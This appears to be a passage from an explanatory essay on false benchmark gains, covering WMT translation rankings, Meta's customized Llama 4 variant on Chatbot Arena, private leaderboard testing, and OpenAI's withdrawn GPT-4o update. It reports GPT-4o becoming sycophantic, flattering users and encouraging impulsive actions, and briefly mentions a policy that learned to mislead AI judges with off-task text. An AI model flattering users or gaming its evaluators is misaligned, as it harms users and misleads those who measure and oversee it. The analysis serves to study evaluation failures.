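Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best in 10 language pairs. People ranked it second overall in English to Russian and English to Czech, ahead of many much larger models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training signal may be one reason for the discrepancy between the rankings, and they note similar shifts in other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. Some drop would be expected anyway from the regressional effect described earlier.

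The human ratings also have faults. In English to Japanese, where Shy-hunyuan-MT had its largest fall after Egyptian Arabic, the scores of the 40 annotators correlated at only 0.28. The paper lists a single annotator for each of English to Czech and Czech to German, so it gives no agreement figure for those pairs.

A translation researcher took a second look at the Serbian results and found invented words that the raters had missed, as well as correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some raters had marked whole translations as wrong only because they used the Latin alphabet. The researcher then rescored nine translations of 40 documents:

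| Translation into Serbian | Official score | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Professional translator | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT moved ahead of GPT-4.1 but stayed behind Gemini. One person's ratings of 40 documents can't establish the order of systems this close together, but they suggest treating small differences in the official ranking with some caution. A few careless raters are a less plausible explanation for a fall from first place to eighth or lower.

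### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on Chatbot Arena, where ratings come from human votes. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Llama 4 model that people could download differed from the experimental version in the arena, and users noticed that it lacked that version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

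The arena also added the released model to its leaderboard. AiNews reports that the model ranked below several older ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In a statement quoted by Willison, the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference. It also updated its leaderboard policies. Meta described the variant as "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and that Meta had labeled the model as experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the rated model wasn't available to download.

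The rating of 1417 may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version. The mistake was treating it as evidence about the released model. Style control could have reduced the experimental version's lead, but it couldn't have shown that the two models were different.

The published statements also don't make clear how Meta produced the style voters preferred. A developer could do this with a reward model trained on arena votes, with examples of friendly answers, or partly with a system prompt. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI judges, but better evidence that people can prefer a style strongly enough to change a model's rank, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

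### Private testing on the same leaderboard

Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants leading up to the Llama 4 release.

This is the best-checkpoint problem on a public leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

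The 27 variants were probably not equally good, and choosing the best is a sensible way to improve a product. The selection does little lasting harm if the chosen model collects enough new votes after its release and the leaderboard uses only those. The number of private tests alone therefore doesn't show how much any published rating was inflated.

The paper's second complaint is about data. It estimates that Google received 19.2% of all data from the arena and OpenAI 20.4%, which gave both companies a large sample of what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues also estimate that access to such data could produce relative gains of up to 112% on Arena-Hard, enough to raise a win rate of 20% to about 42%.

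AI judges matter here because a model judge scores Arena-Hard. Its prompts come from the arena, so training on arena data prepares a model for a very similar test. Singh and colleagues interpret the gain as overfitting to the arena. Some of it could be real improvement on the kinds of requests arena visitors make, and having people rate responses to different requests would help separate the two. The 112% figure is the largest effect they found, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit.

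### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

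In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. It said that in this update it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. By this account, the favorable signal came from users.

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply when they read it. Someone about to quit a job in anger may well approve of a reply that calls the plan brave, and the rating won't change if they regret quitting a month later. The human raters in the earlier studies of persuasive answers had a similar problem, but they were trying to judge correctness, which ChatGPT users aren't asked to do.

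OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and add more guardrails to increase honesty. Willison (2025) had criticized OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin", but welcomed the second for its detailed account of how the company trains and tests updates.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developer and was written after the fact. To test it, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model with less weight on short-term feedback and no other changes, which outsiders can't do. The withdrawal is strong evidence that OpenAI considered the update a mistake, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the problem.

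### How far these cases generalize

In each case, someone checked a favorable result against a different kind of evidence. WMT had planned its human ratings in advance. Llama 4 users could compare the arena's answers with those of a model they could run themselves. Problems with GPT-4o led to its withdrawal within days of its release to a very large number of users. A developer with fewer users or closed weights might never face a comparable check.

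Public reversals cannot be used to estimate how often measured gains are false. Three well-known reversals could come from ten doubtful releases or from several hundred mostly sound ones. Reversals are also more newsworthy than confirmations, while developers may not publish failed human tests or false gains they catch before release.

WMT is a partial exception, because its organizers use a fixed rule to choose which systems people will rate, and they publish every result. Readers can count the confirmations as well as the reversals, as in the 12 comparisons above. But the count comes from translation, where raters can check the output against a source text, and from entrants who knew roughly how the automatic ranking would work.

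The public cases also differ from the laboratory run in which a policy learned to mislead several judges with text that ignored the task. Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good translation system that the metrics overrated, and voters did like the experimental Llama. False gains in released products may be more likely to involve competent models like these, because a developer would probably notice a complete failure before release. Such gains are also harder to detect, since reading a few answers would show that the model is competent but not how much it had improved.
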